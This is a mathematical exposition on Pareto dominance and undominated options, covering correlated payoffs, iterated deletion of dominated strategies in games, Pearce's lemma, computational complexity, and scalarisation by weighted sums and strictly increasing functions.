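Negative correlation between the payoffs enlarges the boundary. Suppose we draw 1,000 points uniformly from the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the two coordinates a correlation of −½. If a point's coordinates add up to 1 − s, any point strictly preferred to it lies in a smaller triangle with s² of the total area. The point is undominated if none of the other 999 points fall in that smaller triangle. This is true of about 55 points on average, compared with 7.5 when the payoffs are independent.

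*Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) treats the same problem in d dimensions and shows that the expected number of Pareto records, points that no earlier point dominates, grows in proportion to n^(1−1/d). This is much faster than the powers of log n that independent payoffs produce. The paper notes that the same method applies to maximal points.

The more payoffs there are, the less strongly they can all conflict with one another. If every two of d payoffs have the same correlation ρ, ρ cannot be below −1/(d − 1). With each payoff scaled to have variance 1, the variance of their sum is d(1 + (d − 1)ρ), which cannot be negative. At the limit this variance is zero, so the sum is constant and every option is undominated. The limit rises from −1 with two payoffs to about −0.034 with 30.

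Researchers in many-objective optimisation, which deals with problems that have more than three payoffs, have measured these effects on NK-landscapes. These are artificial problems in which an option is a string of yes-or-no decisions. Each decision adds a random amount to each payoff, which may depend on some of the other decisions. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) generated 30 problems with ten decisions (1,024 options) for each number of payoffs. Fewer than 5% of the options were Pareto efficient with two payoffs, about 50% with seven and more than 99% with 20. The payoffs were independent apart from small accidental correlations. The share at seven payoffs is not far above the 40% for independent random options.

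Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization*, set the correlation between payoffs at values from −0.8 to 0.8 in 3,300 problems with two to four payoffs. Each problem had 18 decisions, giving 262,144 options, and they examined every option. The number of efficient options rose with the number of payoffs and fell as the correlation increased. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) had reported the same pattern with up to five payoffs.

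Correlation between payoffs also affects a search that compares each option only with its neighbours, the options that differ from it in one decision. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the options with no strictly preferred neighbour. In one group of problems with two payoffs, the average number of these options fell from 82,093 at a correlation of −0.9 to 672 at 0.9. With many negatively correlated payoffs, almost every option had no strictly preferred neighbour.

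## Undominated strategies in games

In a game, the payoff of a strategy depends on what the other players do. A player can list each strategy's payoffs against everything the opponent might choose, and compare these lists as the car buyer compares prices and speeds. Which strategies are undominated then depends on which strategies the player thinks the opponent might use. If player 1 works out that player 2 will never use some strategy, player 1 can cross out the payoffs against it, and a strategy that was undominated may become dominated.

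### Dominance and reactivity

Let u₁(x, y) be player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y. The dominance preorder ranks x at least as high as x′ when u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y) for every y. It is a Pareto order with one payoff for each opposing strategy. Suppose strategies a to e from the earlier example belong to player 1, and their two payoffs are those against player 2's strategies L and R. The boundary is again {a, b, b′, c}.

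Game theorists distinguish two ways of beating a strategy:

- x weakly dominates x′ if x pays at least as much against every y and more against at least one. This is strict preference in the dominance preorder.
- x strictly dominates x′ if x pays more against every y.

Carfi instead ranks strategies by the opposing strategies to which they are suitable replies. A decision rule gives, for each opposing strategy y, the set of replies that player 1 considers suitable. The rule need not come from payoffs, but the usual one selects the best replies, which maximize player 1's payoff against y. The reactivity of x is the set of opposing strategies to which x is a suitable reply. In the reactivity preorder, x is at least as good as x′ when the reactivity of x contains that of x′. Two strategies are indifferent if their reactivities are equal, and incomparable if neither reactivity contains the other.

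If every opposing strategy y has a best reply, the two preorders have the same greatest strategies, namely those that achieve the maximum payoff against every y.

The dominance and reactivity preorders can have different undominated strategies. Carfi proves that if x is at least as good as x′ under dominance, it is also at least as reactive, because whenever x′ is a best reply to y, x has at least as high a payoff against y and so is a best reply too. But x can weakly dominate x′ without being more reactive, since it can improve on x′ without being a best reply to any additional strategy. So neither boundary has to contain the other, as two small games show.

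| Game | Payoffs against L and R | Best reply to | On the dominance boundary | On the reactivity boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | L | yes | yes |
| 1 | (1, 0) | L | no | yes |
| 1 | (0, 2) | R | yes | yes |
| 2 | (0, 0) | neither | yes | no |
| 2 | (1, −1) | L | yes | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | R | yes | yes |

In game 1, (1, 1) weakly dominates (1, 0), but the two are equally reactive because both are best replies to L and neither is a best reply to R. In game 2, the three strategies are incomparable under dominance, but (0, 0) is not a best reply to L or R.

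A strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, so it is not on the reactivity boundary if some other strategy is a best reply to something.

### Deleting strategies in rounds

A game is not reduced if some player's boundary leaves out part of their strategy set. In that case, Carfi keeps only the boundaries and compares the remaining strategies again. The second round can remove more strategies because each player's preorder changes when some of the other player's strategies are removed.

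In the earlier Cournot duopoly, a firm producing x against a rival producing y earns x(1 − x − y), so its best reply is (1 − y)/2. As y rises from 0 to 1, the best reply falls from ½ to 0. No output above ½ is a best reply to any rival output, so every output from 0 to ½ is strictly more reactive than those above ½. Each output from 0 to ½ is the best reply to exactly one rival output, which is different for each, so no two of them are comparable. The boundary is therefore the interval from 0 to ½, and both firms can then repeat the calculation.

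| Round | Outputs still available | Best replies to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to ½ |
| 2 | 0 to ½ | ¼ to ½ |
| 3 | ¼ to ½ | ¼ to ⅜ |
| 4 | ¼ to ⅜ | 5/16 to ⅜ |

Each round halves the interval. After ten rounds it is shorter than 0.001, and the only output that survives every round is ⅓. The game's equilibrium is for both players to choose ⅓, since each choice is then a best reply to the other. The argument works because the best-reply function is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two outputs by at least a fixed factor, here ½. Carfï and Ricciardello (2012), in *Topics in Game Theory*, prove the general lemma that repeatedly applying a contraction to a bounded set shrinks its diameter to zero.

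Dominance produces the same intervals. The difference in profit between outputs x and x′ is

(x − x′)(1 − x − x′ − y).

In round 2, for example, y is at most ½. An output x′ below ¼ then earns less than a slightly larger one whatever the rival does, because both factors are positive. *Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* explains the agreement more generally. It shows that when each player's actions form a compact, convex set and payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave in a player's own action, a strategy is dominated by another pure strategy exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief about the opponents. Cournot profit is quasiconcave in a firm's own output because it rises to a single peak and then falls.

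Strategies that survive every round of elimination can still produce an inefficient outcome. Each firm earns 1/9 at the equilibrium but would earn 1/8 if both produced 1/4.

Deletion does not always narrow the options this far. With a third firm, profit is x(1 − x − y − z). The first round again removes outputs above ½. But two rivals that each produce between 0 and ½ can have any total from 0 to 1, so every output from 0 to ½ is still a best reply to some total. Deletion therefore stops after one round, although the only equilibrium is for each firm to produce ¼.

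Selecting strategies by reactivity can also remove too much. In one of Carfi's examples, player 1 chooses x between −1 and 2 and player 2 chooses y between −1 and 1. Carfi specifies only decision rules, but they are the best replies when the players' payoffs are xy and y(x − 1). The game has three equilibria: (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). When y is 0, every x is a best reply for player 1. When y is negative the only best reply is −1, and when y is positive it is 2. These two strategies are therefore strictly more reactive than all the others, and player 1's boundary is {−1, 2}. Player 2's is {−1, 1}, for similar reasons. Restricting the game to these boundaries removes the equilibrium (1, 0), even though no strategy in the original game dominates another.

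The same thing can happen to a game's only equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ. If the players can randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2. For player 1, this strategy is a best reply only to itself, while always showing heads is a best reply to it and to any strategy that favours heads. Always showing heads is therefore strictly more reactive for player 1, and a similar comparison applies to player 2. Deletion removes the equilibrium and leaves a game with no equilibrium in the remaining strategies.

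A more cautious procedure deletes only strategies that are not a reply to any opposing strategy. Carfì and Ricciardello (2009), in *Non-reactive strategies in decision-form games*, show that every equilibrium survives it. It would also solve the Cournot duopoly, since every output that reactivity removes there is not a reply to any remaining opposing output. It would delete nothing in matching pennies.

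### Mixed strategies and Pearce's lemma

A player using a mixed strategy chooses among their ordinary, or pure, strategies with fixed probabilities. A belief assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible choices. With both, a player can compare strategies by expected payoff, which makes dominance and best replies much more closely related.

In game 2, the strategy (0, 0) is never a best reply to L or R alone. It is a best reply if player 1 thinks L and R are equally likely, because all three strategies then have an expected payoff of 0. No mixture strictly dominates (0, 0), because the payoffs of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each sum to zero, so any mixture of them that earns more than 0 against L earns less than 0 against R.

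If the payoffs (0, 0) are changed to (−0.1, −0.1), neither of the other two pure strategies dominates the changed strategy, because each loses 1 against L or R. But an equal mixture of the two strictly dominates it, with an expected payoff of 0 against both L and R. The changed strategy is also no longer a best reply to any belief, since one of the other two always has an expected payoff of at least 0.

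In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) proved that in a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some belief exactly when no mixed strategy strictly dominates it. Battigalli (2026) gives a short proof in *Justifiability and Dominance*. For a strategy s, let D(m, μ) be the expected gain from switching from s to a mixed strategy m under belief μ.

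1. Strategy s is a best reply to some belief exactly when there is a μ for which no switch gains anything. In symbols, the minimum over μ of the maximum over m of D(m, μ) is at most 0.
2. No mixed strategy strictly dominates s exactly when every m fails to gain against at least one opposing strategy y. In symbols, the maximum over m of the minimum over y of D(m, y) is at most 0.
3. The gain under a belief is a weighted average of the gains against each y. An average is never lower than its smallest component, so the minimum over beliefs equals the minimum over single opposing strategies, and we can replace y with μ in step 2.
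4. The two expressions now differ only in the order of the minimum and maximum. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that they are equal.

For (−0.1, −0.1), the common value is 0.1 because switching to the equal mixture gains 0.1 against both L and R, and no switch gains more under the 50–50 belief. For (0, 0), the common value is 0.

Battigalli points out that Wald proved a closely related theorem about statistical rules in the 1940s, before Pearce discovered the result.

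The lemma also explains why Levi's rule excluded strategy b (3, 3). The weights in that rule act as beliefs about the opponent, and an equal mixture of a (6, 1) and c (1, 6) strictly dominates b because its expected payoff is 3½ against both L and R. If the payoffs only rank the outcomes by preference, this average has no meaning and b remains undominated.

A weakly dominated strategy can still be a best reply to some belief. In one of Battigalli's examples, one strategy pays 4 against L and 1 against R, while another pays 4 against L and 0 against R. The first weakly dominates the second, but the second is a best reply for a player who is certain of L. If the player gives R any positive probability, the first has the higher expected payoff. In a finite game, no mixed strategy weakly dominates a given strategy exactly when that strategy is a best reply to some belief that gives every opposing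 strategy a positive probability.

Pearce's lemma still holds with several opponents if beliefs can treat the opponents' choices as correlated, as the definition in lecture slides from Columbia University allows. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extends the lemma from finite to compact strategy sets, for payoffs that vary continuously with the opponents' strategies. The proof uses a separation argument instead of the minimax theorem. The payoffs of an undominated strategy lie outside a convex set of payoffs that mixtures can beat, and the surface separating them from that set gives a belief to which the strategy is a best response.

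Applying the lemma in every round connects deletion with players' reasoning about each other's reasoning. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to a belief that gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best replies to such beliefs, and so on. Douglas Bernheim and Pearce independently showed in 1984 that in finite two-player games these are exactly the strategies that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones, as *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) recounts. Rationalizable strategies need not form an equilibrium. With three Cournot firms, for example, a firm can justify any output from 0 to ½ by expecting its rivals to produce a suitable total, and the rivals can justify their outputs in the same way. Asheim and Dufwenberg add that a rationalizable strategy can be weakly dominated, as (4,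 0) is.

### When the order of deletion matters

In a finite game, the order in which players delete strictly dominated strategies doesn't affect which strategies remain at the end, even if players don't delete all they can at each step. If m strictly dominates x, it still gives a higher payoff than x after some opposing strategies have been deleted. If m has been deleted too, some other strategy strictly dominated it, and that strategy also strictly dominates x. Because the game is finite, repeating this replacement leads to a dominating strategy that is still available. A strategy that could be deleted at one step can therefore still be deleted later.

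Weak dominance lacks this stability, because one strategy may do better than another against only a single opposing strategy, and eliminating that opposing strategy leaves the two tied. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, give an example. Each cell shows player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | M | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

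Player 2 can delete both M and R, since L gives a higher payoff than either against both U and D. If M is deleted first, U weakly dominates D, and player 1 can delete D. If R is deleted first, D weakly dominates U, and player 1 can delete U. If M and R are deleted together, U and D tie and both survive. Carfi reduces both players' strategy sets to their boundaries in every round, which removes the ambiguity only by fixing the order of deletion in advance.

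All three results give each player 1, but in other games the order changes what a player earns.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If player 1 deletes only Top, Right weakly dominates Left for player 2, and player 1 ends up with 2. If player 1 deletes only Bottom, Left weakly dominates Right, and player 1 ends up with 1.

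The trouble arises because player 2 is indifferent between Left and Right when player 1 chooses Middle, but player 1 is not. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where outcomes that tie for one player also tie for the other. Pauly (2009), in *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination*, notes that repeated weak deletion in zero-sum games has a unique result, apart from differences between equivalent strategies. Pauly also notes that neither kind of deletion creates new equilibria in a finite game, and that strict deletion never removes any, but weak deletion can. In the game above, deleting player 1's strategy D removes the equilibrium (D, L).

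### Infinite games

With infinitely many strategies, the order of deletion can matter even for strict dominance. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance*, Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002) showed that deletion can also produce false equilibria, leave no strategies, or need more rounds than can be numbered with the whole numbers.

The simplest case has a single player, who chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number. Every choice has a larger one that strictly dominates it, so deleting all dominated strategies at once leaves nothing. But the player could first delete every number above ½, since each is dominated by a larger number, and then delete every number below ½, leaving only ½. No remaining strategy dominates ½, yet the player would do better with any number deleted in the first round. By changing the cut-off, the player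 can make any number the sole survivor.

Cofinality fails here again. The boundary is empty, so no undominated strategy can replace the deleted ones. Compactness prevents this. Dufwenberg and Stegeman proved that the order of deletion does not matter if strategy sets are compact and each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in that player's own strategy. If payoffs are continuous in all the strategies together, the unique result is also non-empty. False equilibria cannot arise if best replies always exist.

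Another remedy changes the rule for deleting strategies. *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* defines a procedure in which the order of deletion never affects the result, whatever the strategy sets and payoffs. Crescenzi (2025) explains in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* that this procedure lets a player delete a strategy because of a better one that has already been deleted. In the one-player game, 0.9 can still be used to eliminate ½ after 0.9 has been deleted, so ½ is deleted too and no strategies remain.

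Crescenzi gives an exact condition for the two procedures to have the same results. Whenever ordinary deletion ends with some strategies left, each one must be either undominated or strictly dominated by an undominated strategy, counting deleted strategies among the possible dominators. The condition must hold at the end of the process, because it can hold after every finite number of rounds and still fail in the limit.

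In Crescenzi's example, player 1 chooses from 0, ⅔, ⅘, … and 1, and player 2 from ½, ¾, ⅚, … and 1. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both receive 0 if both choose 1. At first, the only strictly dominated strategy is 0. Once it is deleted, only ½ is dominated, then only ⅔, then only ¾, and so on. Only one strategy can be deleted at each step, so the order of deletion cannot matter. After infinitely many rounds, only the pair (1, 1) remains, and it pays both players 0. This result is unique but not sensible, because either player could earn more by returning to any of their deleted strategies except 0.

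### How hard repeated deletion is to compute

Checking whether one pure strategy dominates another only requires comparing their payoffs. To check for dominance by a mixture, Conitzer and Sandholm use a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

To test for strict dominance, we add a constant that makes all payoffs positive, then give each pure strategy a non-negative weight. The weighted payoffs must sum to at least the tested strategy's payoff against every opposing strategy, and we make the total weight as small as possible. A mixture strictly dominates the tested strategy exactly when this minimum is below 1, because assigning the remaining probability to any pure strategy then raises every payoff. In the example with (−0.1, −0.1), adding 2 changes that strategy's payoffs to (1.9, 1.9) and the other two strategies' payoffs to (3, 1) and (1,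 3). Weights of 0.475 on each of the other two give (1.9, 1.9), and their total of 0.95 confirms the dominance. For (0, 0), the total cannot fall below 1, so no mixture strictly dominates it.

Since the order of deletion does not affect the result, a computer can carry out repeated strict deletion by running this test until no more strategies can be deleted. This takes polynomial time in the size of the game.

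With weak deletion, following one order is easy, but Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether some order deletes a given strategy is NP-complete, even with two players and only payoffs of 0 and 1. Deciding whether some order leaves each player with a single strategy is also NP-complete. No known algorithm solves either problem in polynomial time.

Their proof turns a problem in logic into a game. The problem is to set variables to true or false so that several clauses, such as "v is true or w is false", all hold.

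1. For each variable v, player 1 has a strategy that stands for "v is true" and one that stands for "v is false". Player 2 has a strategy t_v for each variable and one shared strategy, t₁.
2. Player 1 can delete the "true" strategy only when t_v has gone and t₁ has not, and the "false" strategy only when t₁ has gone and t_v has not. No order allows both deletions, so deleting one of the two amounts to setting v.
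3. Player 2 has a strategy for each clause and can delete it only after player 1 has deleted a strategy for a setting that satisfies the clause.
4. Player 1 can delete the target strategy only after all the clause strategies have gone.

Some order deletes the target exactly when the logical problem has a solution.

In two-player constant-sum games, by contrast, deciding whether weak deletion can remove a given strategy takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it can reach a particular smaller game remains NP-complete.

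Strict deletion also becomes harder if dominating mixtures may use only a few pure strategies, a limit a player might want so that the reason for each deletion is easy to follow. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that the order of deletion then matters, and a slightly corrected version of their example shows why. Player 1's strategies have payoffs (7, 0, 0), (0, 7, 0), (3, 3, −0.1), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1), and player 2 cannot delete anything. (The original has (3, 3, 0), which ties in the last column with the mixture meant to dominate it.) Suppose mixtures may use at most two strategies. An equal mixture of (3, 3, −0.1) and (0, 0, 3) strictly dominates (1, 1, 1). But an equal mixture of (7, 0, 0) and (0, 7, 0) strictly dominates (3, 3, −0.1), and if (3, 3, −0.1) is deleted first, dominating (1, 1, 1) takes a mixture of three strategies. With a limit of three strategies, deciding whether some order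 deletes a given strategy is NP-complete.

Allowing mixtures can also make dominance easier to check. In a Bayesian game, each player learns some private information, called a type, before acting, and a pure strategy specifies an action for every type. With ten types and three actions, a player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure strategies. Conitzer and Sandholm show that deciding whether any pure strategy dominates a given one is NP-complete, while a linear programme of manageable size can determine whether any mixture does.

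### Players with incomplete preferences

So far each player has had numerical payoffs, so a player could be unable to rank two strategies only because of uncertainty about the opponent. A player may also be unable to rank the outcomes themselves. *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences* (Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen, 2015) extends rationalizability to this case.

Kokkala and colleagues do without probabilities, arguing that players who cannot rank all the outcomes can hardly be expected to rank lotteries over them. They define a belief as the set of opposing strategies that a player considers possible. A strategy is dominated relative to a belief if some other strategy leads to a strictly preferred outcome against everything in that set. They prove that the rationalizable strategies are the largest sets, one for each player, in which no strategy is dominated relative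 to the opponents' sets. Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies finds exactly these sets in a finite game. In an infinite game, it never removes a rationalizable strategy but may leave some that are not rationalizable.

They prefer this concept to equilibrium because a player who cannot rank an equilibrium strategy against some alternative has no clear reason not to switch.

Suppose player 1 judges outcomes by two criteria.

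| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **s** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **t** | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

Player 2 prefers L if player 1 chooses s, and R if player 1 chooses t. Player 1 cannot compare s with t against L, so neither dominates the other and all four strategies are rationalizable. Suppose everyone learns that player 1 cares about criterion 1 at least as much as criterion 2. If criterion 1 has weight w, s scores 1 + 2w against L and t scores 2 − w, so s is better whenever w is at least ½, and s is also better against R. Player 1 can therefore delete t, after which player 2 deletes R, and only (s, L) remains.

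Kokkala and colleagues show that adding preferences in this way never makes a new strategy rationalizable if the original preferences are kept. Each added preference can only create more dominance. An analyst who knows only some of the players' preferences can therefore delete strategies without having to restore them later.

Rankings that go further than dominance may be reversed once the player decides how to weigh the criteria. *On categorical approach to derived preference relations in some decision making problems* examines a cautious player who ranks strategies by the outcomes they guarantee. Suppose one strategy leads to (2, 1) or (1, 3), depending on the opponent, and another leads to (4, 0) or (0, 5). The first guarantees at least 1 on each criterion and the second guarantees only 0, so the cautious player prefers the first. But if the player then adds the two criteria together,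 the first strategy guarantees a total of 3 and the second guarantees 4, which reverses the ranking. The dominance preorder avoids this reversal because it leaves the two strategies incomparable until the player decides how to weigh the criteria.

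## Replacing the preorder with a single score

A score gives every option a number, so a chooser who maximises it never faces incomparable options. A car buyer who considers €1,000 to be worth λ km/h of top speed can score each car by its speed minus λ times its price in thousands of euros. The Ferrari scores highest when λ is below 0.44, the BMW when λ is between 0.44 and about 1.91, and the Beetle when λ is above that. The Lincoln never scores highest. In this example, every undominated car scores highest for some λ, but other sets contain undominated options that no weighting of the payoffs selects. More flexible scores can select them, but a single score never shows which options the chooser could not compare, and some preorders have no suitable score.

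### Weighted sums

A weighted sum of payoffs with positive weights is strictly increasing under the Pareto order, so any option that maximises it is undominated. Weighted sums are therefore a reliable way to find one undominated option, but not all of them.

In the running example, strategy b (3, 3) never has the highest weighted sum, which is why Levi's rule excluded it. If payoff 1 has weight w and payoff 2 has weight 1 − w, b scores at least as high as a (6, 1) only when w is at most 0.4, and at least as high as c (1, 6) only when w is at least 0.6. As w rises past ½, the highest-scoring strategy changes directly from c to a, so someone who adjusts the weights in search of a compromise never gets b as the result.

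On a graph of the payoffs, options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards to the last point where it touches the set. That point can't be b, because b lies below the segment joining a and c, whose midpoint is (3½, 3½).

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the midpoint represents. If the payoffs are expected utilities, the chooser can reach it by tossing a coin between a and c, as with mixed strategies. If a, b and c are designs for a building, there may be no design halfway between a and c, in which case the weights exclude b because of an option that does not exist.

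Some evaluation methods build in this exclusion. One is data envelopment analysis, which compares organisations, such as hospitals, by the resources they use and the results they produce. *Using DEA as a tool for MCDM* (Bouyssou, 1999) relates the method's idea of efficiency to "convex efficiency", under which an option must also be undominated by weighted averages of the others. Strategy b fails this test. Bouyssou also gives examples in which data envelopment techniques violate simple principles of choice when people use them to compare options on several criteria.

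### Convex sets of payoffs

Weights work better when the set of available payoffs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If the set is also closed, every undominated point maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. But allowing zero weights lets in dominated points, while requiring positive weights can exclude undominated ones. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) aims to close the gap between these two conditions.

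In this example, the possible payoff pairs fill a unit square with a quarter-disc on top. The first payoff x ranges from 0 to 1, and the second ranges from 0 to 1 + √(1 − x²). The undominated points form the arc from (0, 2) to (1, 1).

- Weights of 1 and 0 ignore the second payoff. Every point on the right-hand edge, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), maximises the sum, but only (1, 1) is undominated.
- Positive weights select every point of the arc except its two ends. The arc is vertical at (1, 1), so a small enough move along it always gains enough of the second payoff to make up for the loss of the first.

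Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every undominated point of such a set is a limit of points that positive weights select. Here, weights of 1 and 1/n select points that approach (1, 1) as n grows. With two payoffs, every limit of points selected by positive weights is also undominated. Che and colleagues note that this can fail with three payoffs. In the earlier example of a disc and the point (1, 0, 1), weights of cos θ, sin θ and a small enough positive number select (cos θ, sin θ, 0). As θ falls to zero, these points converge to (1, 0, 0), which is dominated by (1, 0, 1).

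Che and colleagues show in a supplement to their 2024 article that if the set is a polyhedron, a set with flat faces, every undominated point maximises some positively weighted sum. The mixtures of finitely many options form such a set, so every undominated mixture maximises some positively weighted sum of expected payoffs.

Arthur Geoffrion's 1968 concept of proper efficiency gives a reason for leaving out points such as (1, 1). An undominated option is properly efficient if there is a number M such that any switch that raises one payoff lowers another by at least 1/M as much. Switching from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.6) gains 3 units of the second payoff for each unit of the first lost. Switching to about (0.98, 1.199) gains 10, and the rate rises without limit closer to (1, 1), so no M is large enough. Every maximiser of a positively weighted sum is properly efficient, and in a convex set every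 properly efficient point maximises such a sum. Strategy b is properly efficient, since switching to a or c gains only 1½ units for each unit lost, but it maximises no positively weighted sum because its set is not convex. The point (1, 1) maximises none because the rate of exchange there is unlimited.

Maximising a weighted sum of the payoffs in rounds can reach all the undominated points. The first round may give some payoffs a weight of zero. Each later round chooses among the winners of the previous round and gives positive weight to at least one more payoff, until every payoff has positive weight. Che and colleagues prove that a point in a closed convex set is undominated exactly when some such sequence selects it. To select (1, 1), for example, the first round uses weights of 1 and 0, which leaves the right-hand edge, and the second uses weights of 1 and 1. A single round with weights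 of 1 and ε also selects (1, 1), where ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number.

When the payoffs belong to different people, this procedure generalises serial dictatorship, in which people take turns choosing. Che and colleagues mention its use in allocating school places, public housing and human organs. At Columbia University, groups of students take turns choosing a suite and then presumably settle among themselves who gets which room.

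The two-round procedure gives up continuity. Under an ordinary weighted sum, small enough changes in people's payoffs cannot reverse a strict ranking, but in the two-round procedure a tiny loss to the first person outweighs any gain to the second. Che and colleagues show that the procedure still satisfies the other standard axioms for weighted sums, along with a weaker form of continuity that requires rankings to hold under small changes in some people's payoffs but not necessarily everyone's.

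A nonlinear real-valued score can also select (1, 1). The supplement uses the smallest of several weighted sums. In the example, the smaller of x and (x + y)/2, where y is the second payoff, equals 1 at (1, 1) and is lower everywhere else in the set. Without the division by 2, the score would equal 1 along the whole right-hand edge, so dominated points would maximise it too. To prevent this, the theorem requires the sum whose weights are all positive to be the smallest, or tied for smallest, at every maximiser.

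These results about weights assume a convex set. Maximising in rounds does not find b, because b is eliminated in the first round. A score that rewards balance does find b. For example, if we add a tenth of the sum of the payoffs to the smaller payoff, b scores 3.6 and both a and c score 1.7. This score is strictly increasing under the Pareto order, although it is not a weighted sum.

### A score for each option or menu

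D. J. White proved in 1980 that if a preorder has a strictly increasing function, then for every undominated option x it has one whose only maximisers are x and the options indifferent to x. Maximising such functions can therefore find every undominated option, whatever the shape of the set. Bosi and Zuanon give a short proof in *Upper Semicontinuous Representability of Maximal Elements for Nontransitive Preferences*.

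1. Start with a strictly increasing function f that has an upper bound. If f has none, apply a function such as the arctangent, which preserves the order of the values and keeps them within fixed limits.
2. Raise the values of x and everything indifferent to it to a common number above the upper bound.
3. The new function is still strictly increasing. Raising x could cause a problem only if some option were strictly preferred to x, and none is.

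For example, if we start from the sum of payoffs and raise the scores of b and b′ from 6 to 8, they overtake a and c to become the only maximisers, but no strict preference changes.

In *Multiobjective Optimization, Scalarization, and Maximal Elements of Preorders*, Bevilacqua, Bosi and Zuanon (2018) apply the theorem to problems with several payoffs. With finitely many payoffs, their sum is strictly increasing, so an option is Pareto efficient exactly when it maximises some strictly increasing function. This equivalence requires neither convexity nor continuity.

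Bosi and Zuanon consider White's theorem very important for computation, but its proof doesn't help much in finding undominated options, because we can raise the score of b only after establishing that b is undominated. The theorem is mainly useful conceptually, as it shows that choosing any undominated option is consistent with maximising some score.

Each of White's functions picks out one class of indifferent options. In *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, Gorno and Monteiro (2026) construct a score that picks out all the undominated options in a menu at once. They start from a strictly increasing function v with values between 0 and 1 and assign new scores as follows.

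- Options that are undominated in the menu, and any options indifferent to them, score 1.
- Options to which something in the menu is strictly preferred keep their score v.
- All other options score 1 + v. These are always outside the menu.

The table applies this to the six strategies and to strategy f (4, 4), using a tenth of the sum of payoffs as v.

| Strategy | v | Score for the menu without f | Score for the menu with f |
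|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| b, b′ | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

Both scores are strictly increasing, and the maximisers in each menu are exactly its undominated options. But a and b tie under one score and not under the other.

Gorno and Monteiro use three options to show that sometimes no single score works for every menu. Suppose x is strictly preferred to z, and y is incomparable with both. Both options in the menu {x, y} are undominated, so x and y must have equal scores. The same is true of y and z in the menu {y, z}. Then x and z also have equal scores, which contradicts the strict preference for x over z. In the running example, b, a and d are related in the same way as x, y and z.

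A single score can pick out exactly the undominated options in every menu only if treating incomparable options as equally good never violates transitivity. Such a score u must give u(x) = u(y) whenever neither x nor y is strictly preferred to the other, because both are then undominated in the menu {x, y}. Most incomplete preorders of practical interest fail this condition, so a person who always selects all the undominated options under one of them cannot be maximising a fixed score.

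For any option x, Gorno and Monteiro construct a fixed, strictly increasing score that x maximises in every menu where it is undominated. They assign 1 to x and everything indifferent to it, 1 + v to options strictly preferred to x, and v to the rest.

### When a strictly increasing function exists

Every preorder on a finite set has a strictly increasing function. One such function assigns each option x the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If x ≻ y, then x gets a higher number than y, because x's count includes every option in y's count and also x, which y's count excludes.

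In the running example, b and b′ each score 4; a, c and d each score 2; and e scores 1. This function selects b, whereas the sum of payoffs selects a and c. Both functions respect every strict preference, and nothing in the preorder favors one over the other. The count also depends on details that may be irrelevant, since adding enough copies of a would make its score the highest.

For a countably infinite set x₁, x₂, …, a similar method works if we add 1/2ⁿ, instead of 1, for each xₙ that x is at least as good as.

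A preorder on an uncountable set may have no strictly increasing real-valued function. The lexicographic order on the unit square is an example. Suppose u were such a function. For each t from 0 to 1, u(t, 1) is higher than u(t, 0), so there is an interval of numbers between them. If t < t′, then (t′, 0) is strictly preferred to (t, 1), so the interval for t lies entirely below the one for t′. Each interval therefore contains a rational number that no other interval contains. This is impossible because there are uncountably many intervals and only countably many rational numbers. The order still has a greatest option, (1, 1), so a best choice can exist without a score.

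Gorno and Monteiro trace an exact condition under which a preorder has a strictly increasing function to a 1989 result by Gerhard Herden. A set of options is increasing if it contains everything at least as good as any of its members. A strictly increasing function exists exactly when there is a countable list of increasing sets B₁, B₂, … such that, whenever x ≻ y, some set in the list contains x but not y. Given such a list, we can construct the function by adding 1/2ⁿ to an option's score for each Bₙ that contains it. Conversely, if u is a strictly increasing function, the sets of options that score more than q under u, one for each rational number q, form such a list.

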